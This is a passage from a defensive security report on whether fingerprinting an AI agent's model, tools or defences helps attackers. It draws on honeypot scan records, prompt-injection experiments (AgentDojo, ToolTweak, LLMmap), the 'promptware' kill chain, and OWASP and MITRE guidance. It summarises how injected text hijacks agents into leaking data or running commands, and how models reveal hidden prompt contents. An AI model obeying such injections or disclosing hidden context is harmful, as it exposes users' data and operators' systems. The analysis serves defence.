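The product disclosures came from curious users and researchers. Security companies study what attackers look for by running honeypots that imitate poorly protected AI servers. GreyNoise, which tracks internet scanning, set up honeypots that looked like Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer. The honeypots recorded 91,403 sessions between October 2025 and January 2026, including sessions from two distinct campaigns.

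One campaign tried to make the servers contact an outside address, which would prove they had a particular weakness. The attacks came from 62 addresses in 27 countries, but 99% had the same technical signature, so GreyNoise inferred that the senders shared a tool. GreyNoise judged that they were probably security researchers or bug bounty hunters. Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Using Ollama's Model Downloader as a Server-Side Weapon* (2026) reports the same technique in spring 2026.

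The other campaign, which began on 28 December, accounted for 88% of all sessions. In eleven days, two addresses generated 80,469 sessions (49,955 and 30,514). They sent harmless questions to more than 73 model endpoints, covering every major model family. GreyNoise thinks the aim was to learn which model was answering without raising an alarm. But only about a fifth of the prompts on its published list asked the model to identify itself. The most common prompt was a simple greeting, and a reply to that shows that a model is answering but is weak evidence of which one.

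GreyNoise concluded that a professional attacker was building a list of targets for later exploitation. Its main evidence is that both addresses were also the source of attempts to exploit more than 200 known software vulnerabilities, and its sensors had recorded the addresses over four million times. This history makes it unlikely that the scans were innocent research. However, GreyNoise does not report that either address was later used to attack the mapped servers. Shared addresses are also imperfect evidence that one group was responsible, because hosting companies rent the same address to different customers over time.

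The word "exploitation" can also mislead, because an attacker can profit from access to a model without hijacking an agent. GreyNoise says the campaign was looking for misconfigured proxies, and SecurityWeek's *LLMs in Attacker Crosshairs, Warns Threat Intel Firm* also stresses this. Such a proxy stores a company's keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and other providers and forwards its employees' requests. If the proxy accepts requests from anyone, an attacker can use expensive models at the company's cost. The attacker wants to know the model's name mainly because it determines what the access is worth.

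### Stolen access and its buyers

An independent investigation supports this interpretation. Cohen and Fogel (2026), in *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, analysed 35,000 sessions that the security company Pillar Security recorded in December 2025 and January 2026. They describe a supply chain in which scanners find exposed servers, a second group of machines tests them, and a marketplace resells access at a 40% to 60% discount. On average, the tests came two to eight hours after the scans.

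Cohen and Fogel recommend blocking a range of 256 addresses that they link to the marketplace, and the second address in GreyNoise's campaign is in that range. The overlap doesn't prove the same people were responsible, since it has the same weakness as GreyNoise's argument based on addresses. But the timing and the business model also fit a search for free access better than preparation for prompt injection. Some resellers in the previous section may therefore get their supply from hijacked servers.

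Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* provides the most direct evidence that attackers use a model's identity. Some attackers got into the security company's decoy proxies with a default password and then asked which model was behind them. Wiz says the answer helps an attacker decide whether to steal the provider's key, use up the quota or move on. Because these attackers asked after getting in, the model's name did not help them gain access.

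Hijackers may also disguise the models they find. *OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) reports 172 system prompts that told the model on a decoy to pretend to be one of two more capable models. Someone might do this to resell access under a better model's name, although the paper does not establish who sent the prompts or why. Other criminals use hijacked models themselves. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes an AI agent that takes over exposed models and uses them to steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency.

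### Scans recorded later in 2026

Three later sets of decoys show that large-scale scanning continued. Elzer and colleagues ran theirs at the Technical University of Denmark and in a commercial data centre. Zenity Labs and Vectoral, which both sell security products, ran the other two. *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) describes Vectoral's data. The table's last column counts questions about the model or its instructions, though the teams sorted their traffic differently.

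| Team | Period in 2026 | Requests | Addresses | Lists, versions and status checks | Questions about the model or its instructions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zenity Labs | 22 February–3 June | About 91,000, reconnaissance only | More than 1,400 | Nearly all, including simple greetings | 446 requests, about 0.5% |
| Elzer and colleagues | 29 June–20 September | 290,887 | 2,793 | 79.4% | 4,148 requests, 1.4% |
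| Lenhard | Four weeks from late October | 426,832 | 11,312 | 76.5% | 1.8%, including attempts to bypass safety rules |

The scanners rarely needed a side channel, because an exposed Ollama server directly discloses its list of models to anyone who requests it. Zenity Labs recorded about 31,000 requests for such lists, about 70 times the number of requests for a model to identify itself.

Some visitors did not trust the list and checked the model themselves. Lenhard describes requests that asked for the underlying model's name and told the model not to repeat the label in the request. The most common type of test question was a simple riddle whose numbers changed each time, so that a decoy with prepared answers would fail. These checks resemble the audits that honest customers run on resellers, but are much cruder than LLMmap or KBF. None of these teams reports a visitor using a published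 fingerprinting method.

A single address can send a large share of the requests, so a high total does not mean that there were many attackers. One address sent 63,690 requests to a single decoy run by Elzer and colleagues, or 22% of all the traffic the team recorded. A typical address sent only two or three requests to a decoy. In Lenhard's data, only about 6% of addresses sent requests for a model to generate anything.

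Some of the scanners were harmless. Elzer and colleagues note that research services such as Shodan and Censys routinely catalogue internet servers, so a request for a version number is not proof of an attack. Zenity Labs found that security databases had flagged nine of the ten busiest addresses it observed as suspicious or malicious, but says it could not verify anyone's intent.

Other visitors clearly meant harm. On the Danish team's decoys, they tried to read private files, install cryptocurrency miners and create models altered to output requests for money. Lenhard also recorded attempts to replace the model running on a server. An attacker who succeeded could change the model's tool calls and so compromise the machines of people who relied on it. Most of these attacks exploited the server software or its lack of a password, so the attacker needed to know which software was running but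 not which model.

### Decoys with tools

Evidence from decoy servers that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP) is more relevant to whether reconnaissance helps attack agents. In late 2025, GreyNoise ran three types of decoy MCP server. Scanners found all of them within days, but nobody tried an attack specific to MCP. By late January 2026, MCP reconnaissance made up 60% of the attack traffic on Pillar's decoys. Cohen and Fogel attribute the reconnaissance to a different group from the resellers.

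Scanners can learn about these tools by using the protocol. The SANS Internet Storm Center describes a scanner that sent a valid opening message and waited for an answer. A server that replies will normally list its tools next, because an agent needs the list to do its work.

A decoy from May to July 2026 recorded what some visitors did after making contact. OffSeq's *AI-Native security platform* summarises the results:

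- about 1,000 sources reached the server
- 596 of them used the protocol correctly
- 24 went on to exploit the server, with 628 shell commands and 248 searches of its store of secrets

Somebody later used three of the stolen credentials on a live Amazon cloud account, and in two of those cases tried to run AI models there. The records therefore link scanning and misuse of tools to a later attempt to get free model access. But the 24 attackers were only 4% of the sources that used the protocol, and the decoy had no password, so anyone who found its tools could use them.

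In October 2026, Sekoia reported an attack on a decoy of Flowise, a platform for building agents. The attacker stole the decoy's credentials and tried to turn its agent into an assistant for planning further attacks. As with the exposed models, part of the appeal was that someone else paid for the AI system.

Attackers can also try prompt injections without first finding out which tools an agent has. Wiz found signs of such injections against four kinds of agent software, sent by attackers who could not see the agent's reply. If the agent had a tool for running commands and obeyed, the attacker's server received a signal showing that the agent had the tool. Wiz did not capture the wording of the injections and inferred them from the programs that ran afterwards.

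Wiz also saw attackers extract the main password from the memory of decoys of LiteLLM, a widely used proxy, instead of searching for it on disk. To do this, they had to understand LiteLLM's internal design, which they could have learned from its public source code.

### Missing cases and missing comparisons

Zenity Labs argues that reconnaissance makes later attacks more efficient because the attacker already knows the model, the software version and a plausible way in. The argument is reasonable, but honeypot records don't measure the benefit. Suppose scanners visit all of 1,000 exposed servers and attackers later break into 50 of them. Every server that was broken into had been scanned, but so had the other 950. Without a similar group of attackers who had no scan results, nobody can tell whether the scans raised the success rate.

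Elzer and colleagues came closest to a comparison by running two kinds of decoy. One gave fixed answers, while the other remembered earlier requests and answered simple questions properly. Addresses returned somewhat more often to the more convincing decoys (69% compared with 63%), but those decoys received fewer requests overall. The result does not show how revealing an agent's architecture affects attacks, because the decoys differed in how realistic they were, not in how much they revealed.

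Most of the decoys also imitated model servers or proxies that someone had left open, rather than finished products. An attacker who studied a shop's support agent through its ordinary chat window would not appear in these records. The shop might log the conversation, but a few questions about refunds would look like normal use. A company that noticed an attack might not publish it, just as Quarkslab did not name the client whose assistant it tested.

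Careful attackers are probably underrepresented even in the honeypot data. The changing riddles in Lenhard's records suggest that some visitors test whether a server is genuine, and an attacker who recognises a decoy can leave before doing anything revealing. The absence of reported attacks after the Composer 2 and Manus disclosures is therefore weak evidence that the information was useless to attackers. An attacker who benefited would have had little reason to say so, and the victim might not have known that the disclosure contributed.

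## Experiments that vary what the attacker knows

Honeypot records don't show whether knowing an agent's design makes attacks more successful, because nobody controls what the attackers know. Researchers can control this in an experiment. In the closest published tests, correct knowledge raised the success rate by between almost zero and about 20 percentage points, and a wrong guess sometimes lowered it by far more than a correct one raised it.

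### A fair comparison

A fair test gives informed and uninformed attackers the same opportunities to attack the same agent. To measure how much each fact helps, an experimenter could tell one team nothing and give each of the others one correct fact, such as the model, the list of tools, the system prompt or the defences. Another team would unknowingly receive a wrong fact, because real fingerprinting sometimes produces wrong results.

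The teams would have to be free to redesign their attacks around what they know, because just adding the model's name to a standard message makes little use of the information. The experimenter would also have to count failed attempts.

Many security tests don't compare informed attackers with uninformed ones. *AgentDojo* (2024) is a set of simulated tasks that researchers often use to measure prompt injection, and its standard attack includes the correct names of the user and the model. *AttriGuard* (2026), which tests a defence, includes an attack that assumes the attacker knows the agent's tools. Success rates from such attacks apply to an attacker who already has this information, and they don't show how much it contributed to the success.

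### Right and wrong names

*AgentDojo* includes one such comparison. Its 629 security tests cover office work, workplace chat, banking and travel. The researchers attacked an agent running on GPT-4o with a message that referred to the user and the model in neutral words, then with messages that used correct or incorrect names for them.

Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents*, repeated the comparison with GPT-4o on the banking tasks. They tried to make the agent send out personal data it had seen while working for the user.

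| Names in the attack | Success in *AgentDojo* | Success in Alizadeh and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 45.8% | 12.69% |
| Correct user | 46.1% | 15.8% |
| Correct model | 44.8% | 14.25% |
| Both correct | 47.7% | 16.79% |
| Wrong user | 23.2% | 11.1% |
| Wrong model | 23.7% | 11.1% |

Alizadeh and colleagues write that correct names increase attack success by 4.1%. Their table shows a rise from 12.69% to 16.79%, which is 4.1 percentage points, or about a third in relative terms.

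That gain rests on very few cases. The main experiment had 64 combinations of a user task and an attack, so each extra success adds about 1.6 points. If the test of names was the same size, using the correct model name produced about one extra success, and using both correct names produced two or three. The paper gives no confidence intervals for this test. Its table of defences also reports 7.8% for GPT-4o without a defence on the same banking tasks, and the paper doesn't explain why this differs from the 12.69% baseline. That difference is larger than the best-informed attack's gain over the baseline.

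The *AgentDojo* figures are more precise because, with 629 tests, each rate has a margin of error of about 4 points either way. The gain of 1.9 points from both names could easily be chance, but the loss of more than 22 points from a wrong name could not. Wrong names halved the success rate in *AgentDojo* but reduced it by only an eighth in the 2025 test. Neither paper explains why the drops differ so much.

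Both experiments used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and changed only how the message addressed the model and the user. Neither included an attack designed around GPT-4o's particular weaknesses, though security researchers worry most about attackers using a model's identity in this way.

### When a guess is worth making

The cost of a wrong name means that the value of fingerprinting depends on its accuracy. Let p be the probability that the attacker identifies the model correctly. With the 2025 figures, an attacker who always names the model can expect this success rate:

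p × 14.25% + (1 − p) × 11.1%

An attacker who leaves the name out succeeds 12.69% of the time. The two strategies are equally good when p is about 50%.

| Chance of naming the model correctly | Expected success | Compared with no name |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One in three | 12.2% | −0.5 points |
| 50% | 12.7% | No difference |
| 80% | 13.6% | +0.9 points |
| 95% | 14.1% | +1.4 points |

An attacker who guessed blindly among the three dominant model families would therefore do slightly worse than one who didn't guess at all. The better fingerprinting methods are well over 50% accurate in laboratory tests, so on these figures they would help, but even a perfect method would add less than 1.6 points.

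In *AgentDojo*, by contrast, using the same model's correct name slightly lowered the attack's success rate, so naming the model would not be worthwhile at any level of accuracy. The correct user name raised the rate by 0.3 points and a wrong one lowered it by 22.6, so the attacker would need the correct user name about 99% of the time to break even.

An attacker who doubts the identification of the model can always send the neutral version of the attack, so a poor fingerprint neither helps nor hurts an attacker who knows it is poor. Closed-set methods, which choose from a fixed list of models, give no warning when the real model is missing from the list.

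A small rise in the success rate can still reduce the number of attempts an attacker needs. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about eight on average at a 12.69% success rate and about six at 16.79%. Real attempts are not independent, because an agent that has resisted a message will often resist it again. But two fewer failures could matter to an attacker if each failure could trigger an alarm.

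### Knowing the tools

More recent experiments vary what the attacker knows about an agent's tools. Zang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Knowledge from Tools in LLM Agents*, studied attackers who try to reconstruct the documents or database behind one tool by asking the agent ordinary questions. The attackers see only the agent's final answers. One difficulty is that the agent may answer from a different tool. For example, a customer who wants to copy a shop's internal refund guidelines might keep getting text from its product catalogue.

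In the first version of the test, the attacker had rough descriptions of the agent's other tools but not their exact names or arguments. In the second version, the attacker had to guess what the other tools might be.

| | With descriptions of the other tools | With guesses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Records recovered | 74.3% | 66.3% |
| Text recovered | 83.2% | 76.7% |
| Similarity in meaning | 90.2% | 85.5% |

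The averages cover six datasets and three kinds of tool, so this test is broader than the ones with names. An attacker given correct descriptions recovered a share of records 8 percentage points higher than one who guessed, but the guessing attacker still recovered almost nine-tenths as many. This suggests that hiding an agent's list of tools gives limited protection if an outsider can guess which tools that type of agent is likely to have.

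In both versions, the attacker already knew roughly what the target tool did. Zang and colleagues note that an attacker can learn this from public information, such as the agent's advertised abilities. The experiment therefore measures how much it helps to know about the neighbouring tools. It did not test an attacker who is unaware that the target tool exists, who would presumably do much worse.

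*ToolTweak* (Sneh, Yan and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger effect in tool marketplaces. A dishonest supplier, competing with four similar tools, changes its own tool's name and description so that agents will choose it more often than the 20% an even split would give. The attack reached a selection rate of about 80% when the supplier knew the competing tools and had a sample of users' requests, and about 60% when it had neither.

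The attack succeeded this often against only one of the six models in the main experiment, DeepSeek Chat. The other five ended between 34% and 74%, so the 20-point gap may not apply to them. The comparison also changes two things at once, so it can't separate the value of knowing the rival tools from the value of seeing users' requests.

### Knowing the defence

Sneh and colleagues also tested a defence in which the agent's model rewrites every tool description in neutral language before choosing a tool. They compared text the attacker developed against an undefended agent with text developed against the defended one. For contrast, they added the same promotional text to each tool for all models. The table shows how often agents chose the attacker's tool.

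| Model | Adapted text, no defence | Adapted text, defence on | Text adapted to the defence, defence on | Fixed text, no defence | Fixed text, defence on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek Chat | 81.6% | 48.6% | 59.7% | 68.6% | 30.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 48.6% | 30.1% | 37.5% | 56.1% | 21.3% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 73.6% | 63.3% | 67.9% | 76.4% | 37.5% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 50.7% | 32.7% | 44.8% | 89.4% | 22.7% |
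| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.9% | 27.2% | 34.4% | 38.1% | 20.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 45.9% | 34.3% | 46.7% | 61.2% | 32.7% |

Adapting the text to the defence raised the selection rate on every model, by 5 to 12 points. Some of that gain comes from the several rounds of feedback the attacker had from the defended agent, so an attacker who was only told about the defence might gain less.

Against undefended agents, the fixed text beat the adapted text on five of the six models, even though it took no account of the target. With the defence on, the adapted text did better on all six. If this pattern holds more widely, tests on undefended agents will tend to understate how much an attacker gains from reconnaissance.

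These models were small or inexpensive, and winning a contest between similar tools is easier than making an agent break its operator's rules. Still, this is the best evidence here that knowing a defence helps an attacker more than knowing a name.

### Why the target's identity could matter more

One argument that attackers benefit more from knowing the model is that models fail in different ways. In the experiments by Alizadeh and colleagues, requests for personal data but not a password succeeded 93% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 55% of the time against Llama 4. Requests for a password alone failed every time on five of the six models, all except Llama 4. An attacker who knew which model an agent used could choose a goal that was realistic for that model.

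The same results show a limit to that argument. Leaving out the password was the best choice against the models in general, so an attacker could do this without knowing which model was running. A difference between models helps an informed attacker only if it changes which attack is best.

Professional testers seem to expect such differences. *Agent Against Agent* (2026) describes an automated system that looks for prompt-injection weaknesses in agents. For each strategy, the system records which types of task it applies to, which models it has worked on, which it would probably work on, and which it hasn't been shown to transfer to. Someone using these records needs to know the target to get the most from them, but the fact that the system keeps them doesn't show how much they improve the results.

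Identifying the model also lets an attacker prepare away from the target. If the model is open, the attacker can download it and design an attack using its internal calculations. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) adapts two attacks to agents, one of this type and one that needs only a model's replies. If the model is closed, the attacker can still practise on the developer's own service. Pasquini and colleagues point out in their LLMmap paper that the target then receives far fewer suspicious requests, and that its rate limits no longer slow the attacker.

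That advantage could be substantial even if the final attack succeeded no more often. None of the experiments above would detect it, because they measure success and not how many times the attacker had to interact with the target. That number matters because an operator's alarms might catch an attacker who makes a hundred clumsy attempts but miss one who makes a single well-prepared attempt.

The argument is more direct for tools, because an agent can't send money without a tool for sending it. In *AgentDojo*, a defence that limited the agent to the tools it needed for the user's task cut the attack success rate to 7.5%. The defence could not help in the 17% of test cases where those tools were enough for the attack. This result shows how much the available tools matter, but not whether the attacker has to know about them in advance. An attacker can ask for a result and leave the agent to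 find a suitable tool, as the attackers in Wiz's records apparently did.

### Attacks that work on many models

Identifying the target is less valuable when one attack works on every likely target. In a hypothetical example, an attacker has three attacks, and the target is equally likely to be model A or model B.

| | Success on A | Success on B | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attack X | 60% | 20% | 40% |
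| Attack Y | 30% | 50% | 40% |
| Attack Z | 50% | 50% | 50% |

An attacker who knows which model the agent runs uses attack X on model A and attack Y on model B, and succeeds 55% of the time on average. An attacker who doesn't know can use attack Z, which succeeds 50% of the time, so knowing the model adds only 5 percentage points. If Z didn't exist, an uninformed attacker would succeed only 40% of the time, and knowing the model would add 15 points. If the attacker's fingerprinting is right only 80% of the time, choosing between X and Y succeeds 0.8 × 55% + 0.2 × 25% = 49% of the time, so the attacker would do better to ignore the fingerprint and use Z.

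So the size of the benefit depends on how good the best general attack is, and the evidence on that is mixed. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) cites research from 2023 that found strings of text able to defeat the safety training of several models at once. Sneh and colleagues took the tool description that worked best on one model and tried it on others. Agents running on DeepSeek chose the attacker's tool about 60% of the time, whichever model had written the description. Agents running on Gemini or Llama mostly chose it 20% to 40% of the time, compared with 20% expected by chance.

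An attack's success depended more on the target model than on the model used to develop the description. On DeepSeek, a description developed on another model was about 20 points less effective than the best one developed on DeepSeek, but it still tripled the tool's share. The most effective description for a model was often one that the same model had written, so an attacker who knows the model has some advantage. For Gemini and Llama, the main use of that knowledge might be in deciding to look for an easier target.

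An attacker can also make up for missing knowledge by trial and error. *AgentDojo* measured how often attacks would succeed if the attacker used the most effective of four differently worded messages for each task. This added about 10 points to the success rate of the best single message, compared with 1.9 points for knowing both names. In the 2025 repetition, knowing the names added more (4.1 points) than choosing the best message for each task (2.5 points). Choosing the best message requires seeing which ones work, which in practice takes several attempts. An attacker can make those attempts against a public chatbot that anyone may try for free, but perhaps not against a bank that blocks an account after the first suspicious message.

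Attackers have little left to discover about products such as Codex and Claude Code, whose instructions or source code are already in circulation. They can also install a commercial coding agent and practise on their own copy without knowing which model it uses. Knowing the design of such an agent may be very useful to an attacker, but hiding the remaining details would remove little of that knowledge. A company's internal agent is different, because outsiders can neither install it nor read its documentation.

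### Where the claim of a benefit comes from

The fingerprinting studies offer little evidence on what happens after identification, because neither Yan and colleagues nor Lugoloobi and colleagues attacked the agents they identified. Lugoloobi and colleagues write that an attacker who knows the model can avoid general probing entirely. They base this on earlier work, including LLMmap, which they say demonstrated that knowing the model enables targeted attacks.

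Pasquini and colleagues demonstrated such an attack once. They ran a local copy of HuggingChat, an open-source chat program that can search the web, on Phi-3-mini, a small open model from Microsoft. LLMmap ranked the correct model first. They then used their own copy of Phi-3-mini to tailor a prompt injection, and the chat program gave the simulated user the false investment advice the researchers had chosen.

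This shows that someone can go from fingerprinting to a successful attack, but not that the fingerprinting was necessary, because the demonstration has no untailored attack for comparison. The paper refers readers to an earlier study of the attack technique, by Pasquini and two other colleagues, for that comparison. Such a study can show that tailored attacks are stronger, but the benefit of fingerprinting also depends on how often the attacker tailors the attack to the wrong model.

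The demonstration was also an easy case. Phi-3-mini is an open model, so the attackers could use its internal calculations. Pasquini and colleagues argue that the same approach would work for a closed model such as GPT-4o through OpenAI's service, but they didn't test this. The program they attacked could search the web and answer questions, whereas a support agent with a refund tool may have separate checks on its actions.

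A fingerprinting team already has agents running on known models, so it could fill much of this gap with modest effort. For each agent, it could choose one attack using the fingerprint and another without it, then run both and compare the results across all the agents, including those the fingerprint misidentified.

### Reconnaissance after the attacker gets in

In conventional hacking, attackers gather information before they break in. In their January 2026 analysis, Brodt and colleagues argue that attacks on agents often follow a different order. They use the word "promptware" for malicious prompts that behave like malware, and divide an attack into seven stages:

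1. The malicious text enters the model's input.
2. It overcomes the model's safety training or the operator's rules.
3. It finds out what the agent can reach.
4. It establishes itself in stored data or memory.
5. It receives new orders from the attacker.
6. It spreads to other agents, programs or users.
7. It achieves the attacker's goal, such as stealing data.

In the third stage, reconnaissance, the attacker's text instructs the model to find out which files, tools and other agents are available, and to choose its next action based on the result. This is useful when the attacker puts malicious text on a website without knowing which agents will read it. The attacker doesn't need to fingerprint the agent in advance, because the hijacked agent already has access to its own hidden context.

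Brodt and colleagues say that attackers can skip reconnaissance, and that many do, because they prepare every step in advance for a particular product. Their table of 36 studies and incidents, from February 2023 to January 2026, marks reconnaissance in only one, a demonstration from August 2024. In 18 of the 36, the attack established itself in stored data or memory.

The figure of one in 36 doesn't show that attackers can do without knowledge of their target, because the table counts only information gathered through the malicious text during the attack. It leaves out what the attackers had already learned from documentation, experiments or using the product. Most of the targets were well-known products such as Microsoft 365 Copilot, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and ChatGPT, which researchers can study for as long as they like. An attack with every step fixed in advance may depend on more knowledge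 of the target than one that gathers information as it runs.

A case from July 2025 shows how specific that knowledge can be. Salesforce's Agentforce, a platform for business agents, had a list of trusted web domains. One had expired, and researchers showed that anyone could buy it for $5 and use it to receive customer data. Knowing the model's name would not have helped an attacker find this weakness, which was in how a defence was configured.

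Nearly all the attacks in the table worked. Like the honeypot records, the table has no comparison group, so it can't show whether attackers who knew more succeeded more often. It also doesn't record how many attempts each attack took to develop, and prior knowledge of the target might have helped most by reducing that number.

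## Guidance on whether to keep an agent's design secret

Operators have to decide what to hide without good measurements of how much attackers gain from knowing it. OWASP and MITRE, two non-profits that publish security guidance, both advise releasing little technical detail. But OWASP also tells operators to design agents assuming that outsiders will learn whatever the model receives. The two recommendations are compatible if secrecy is an extra layer and no protection depends on it.

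### From leaked prompts to hidden context

OWASP's 2025 list of the main security risks for applications built on language models ranks system prompt leakage seventh. *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* defines this as the risk that the instructions steering a model also contain sensitive information not meant for outsiders.

OWASP argues that when a prompt leaks, the real problem is an earlier mistake, such as putting a database password in the prompt or relying on the model to enforce rules about which users may do what. It adds that attackers can work out many of the prompt's rules by using the application and watching how it responds, even if they never see the exact wording.

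The OWASP (2026) list, published in August, renamed the category "Hidden Context Exposure" and widened it. According to *Hidden Context Exposure*, a Chinese-language tutorial (Eric, 2026), the category now covers the unauthorised extraction, inference or reconstruction of instructions and operational context not meant for users, including tool schemas and retrieved policy documents. Because the definition includes inference, it covers side channels that reveal this context even when the model never repeats it.

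The training company SecureFlag says in its guide to the new category, *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM*, that an exposure matters for security when it materially increases what an attacker can do. It counts leaked tool schemas even if they contain no password, because the names and arguments give an attacker specific targets.

The category is eighth on the new list, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. Its rank fell by one place, although Meiri (2026) writes in *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026* that it has risen in prominence. The ranking is also a poor guide to how often attacks happen. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection, which is first, would not make the top ten if OWASP counted only recorded incidents. OWASP says this is because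 companies work hard to stop such attacks, so fewer successful ones reach public databases.

OWASP's 2025 entry gives operators four pieces of advice:

- Keep passwords, keys and permission structures out of the system prompt.
- Avoid relying on the prompt to control behaviour strictly.
- Check the model's output with an independent system.
- Enforce permissions in software outside the model, and give each agent only the access its task needs.

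One of OWASP's examples fits this advice badly. In it, a bank chatbot's prompt mentions a daily transaction limit of $5,000, and OWASP writes that knowing the limit allows attackers to bypass it. That would be true only if the model, rather than the bank's payment system, enforced the limit.

OWASP's 2025 entry tells developers not to treat the system prompt as a secret, but an SC Media article says OWASP advises guarding it like an API key.

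Eric tested whether the place where an application puts hidden text affects how well the model protects it. He gave a Gemma 4 model an invented policy containing a code and three facts. He put the policy in the system prompt, in a block labelled as developer instructions, in a retrieved document or in a tool schema. He tested each version with five requests to reveal the policy and five ordinary requests.

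| Place of the policy | Exact code revealed | At least two of the three facts revealed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System prompt | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Developer instructions | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Retrieved document | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Tool schema | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

None of the 20 ordinary requests revealed anything. In nine of the ten replies without an exact match, the model still revealed the policy but added backslashes to the code. A filter looking for the exact code would have missed all nine. The test shows that labelling text as instructions or as a tool description doesn't stop a model from repeating it, but it used one model and a small sample, so it can't show which place is safest.

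### How MITRE classifies the search for information

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a regularly updated catalogue of attacks on AI systems, groups techniques by the attacker's immediate goal. "Reconnaissance" means gathering information to plan an attack, while "Discovery" mostly means exploring a system after getting in. Brodt and colleagues use "reconnaissance" for the stage in which a hijacked agent looks for files and tools, but that stage is closer to Discovery in ATLAS.

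MITRE has separate entries for the model, its instructions and its tools. An attacker can learn the model's family from documentation or by analysing its responses, then look for attacks that suit it. *Discover LLM System Information* covers the system prompt, special characters and keywords that indicate what the model can do. *Discover AI Agent Configuration* covers an agent's tools and services, which an attacker might find in a settings file or by asking the agent. According to *Tool Definitions*, the list of tools shows which data an agent can reach and whether it can send data out, for example by email. An attacker can use this to choose the most valuable targets.

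The catalogue also treats system prompts as something to steal. MITRE's *Extract LLM System Prompt* describes them as valuable intellectual property that can give a provider a competitive advantage. PromptRiskDB's third-party copy of the entry lists it under "Exfiltration", the theft of data.

MITRE also labels techniques by maturity, as feasible, demonstrated or realized. It rates discovering the model's family as feasible, the lowest label. That may be out of date, since attackers on Wiz's decoys asked which model they had reached. In PromptRiskDB's copies, extracting a system prompt is rated feasible when the goal is theft, but PromptRiskDB's *System Prompt* rates discovering one as demonstrated. The labels describe how well established a technique is, not how much the information improves a later attack.

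### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 the Dutch-born linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs set out requirements for military ciphers. One was that only the key should have to stay secret, so that the rest of the system could fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. An army can change a key quickly after a soldier is captured, but replacing all its cipher devices and retraining the people who use them takes much longer.

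The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) applied the same idea to computers in its 2008 guide to server security. It advised that a system's security should not depend on keeping its implementation or components secret.

An agent's credentials, such as database passwords and the tokens that prove a customer has logged in, are the equivalent of a cryptographic key. An operator can replace a stolen password in minutes, but changing the model means testing the whole agent again, and outsiders may be able to identify the new model from its answers or actions. The operator should therefore assume that outsiders can discover the model's name, the system prompt and the list of tools.

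A password moved out of the prompt is still exposed if it ends up in an unprotected file. MITRE's *AI Agent Configuration* lists prompt files, tool settings and deployment settings among the files attackers may target. MITRE's *Credentials from AI Agent Configuration* notes that developers often keep keys in such files for convenience instead of using a secret manager or encrypted vault. With a secret manager, the harness can fetch the key when it runs a tool call, without passing it to the model.

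A permission rule, such as one that lets customers see only their own records, doesn't have to be secret, but software outside the model has to enforce it.

The comparison with ciphers is imperfect because a good cipher resists attackers who know exactly how it works, while prompt injections still work on language models, and someone who knows which model an agent uses can practise on a copy. The principle therefore can't make the model itself safe, but operators can apply it to the ordinary software around the model, where OWASP wants them to put their controls. According to Infosecurity Magazine, OWASP advises operators to assume that attackers will eventually get past the model's instructions, and to limit what the model can do and where its output can go.

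Kerckhoffs's principle also doesn't require anyone to publish a design. It requires only that the system remain secure if the design becomes known.

### The case for concealment

Another OWASP guide, *General controls*, recommends minimising access to technical details because attackers use them to select and tailor attacks. It suggests considering this risk before publishing technical articles, and says it helps if attackers are less familiar with the technology. OWASP says operators have to weigh secrecy against the need for transparency.

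MITRE similarly recommends, in guidance reproduced by PromptRiskDB, that organisations limit what they publish about the AI in their products. The attack techniques listed under this recommendation involve searching public sources, collecting published files and building a substitute model to practise on, but not asking a deployed agent about itself. Publishing less makes an attacker's preparation harder, but it can't stop someone from learning about the agent by using it.

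Secrecy can also give defenders warning of an attack, because attackers have less need to probe an agent if they can read its tool list online. Meiri, writing for Akamai, which sells a firewall for AI applications, says that attackers increasingly map an application's tools and rules before they attack, so a company that detects the probing can stop the attack early. The reasoning is sound despite Akamai's commercial interest, but none of the experiments on attackers' knowledge measured how many warnings secrecy produces.

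A written policy can also reveal its own gaps. If a shop's instructions list the situations in which the agent must ask for proof of a lost parcel, a dishonest customer can look for one the list leaves out. OWASP describes system prompts as a special category of sensitive output because attackers can use them to get around protections written into the prompt.

In the experiments, knowing the defence seemed to help attackers more than knowing the model's name. An operator may therefore give up little by publishing its model's name if it keeps the details of its fraud checks private. NIST's later guidance on cyber resilience also includes obfuscation among the many techniques that operators can combine.

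Concealment also makes it harder for customers to check what they are paying for. An instruction never to reveal a secret can itself create a side channel, as the refusals in the Nevan study showed. Each technical measure covers only one kind of leak. Restricting token probabilities protects the model's width, padding hides packet sizes, and output filters catch known text in replies.

### What operators publish

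OpenAI publishes the instructions for its coding agent, Codex. Anthropic began publishing the system prompts for its Claude chat apps in August 2024, but it has tried to keep the source code of Claude Code private. When that code leaked in March 2026, Anthropic said it contained no credentials, the secrets that matter most by Kerckhoffs's standard.

OpenClaw's threat model, *Discovery (AML.TA0008)*, lists no specific protection against someone asking the agent what tools it has, and rates the remaining risk as low. Accepting that risk is reasonable for a general-purpose agent whose users control the machine it runs on. A bank might decide differently about an internal agent whose tools reveal how the bank investigates fraud.

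These cases don't show which policy is safer. The products differ in their users, tools and protections, and none of the companies has published a comparison of attacks before and after disclosure.

### A support agent whose prompt is public

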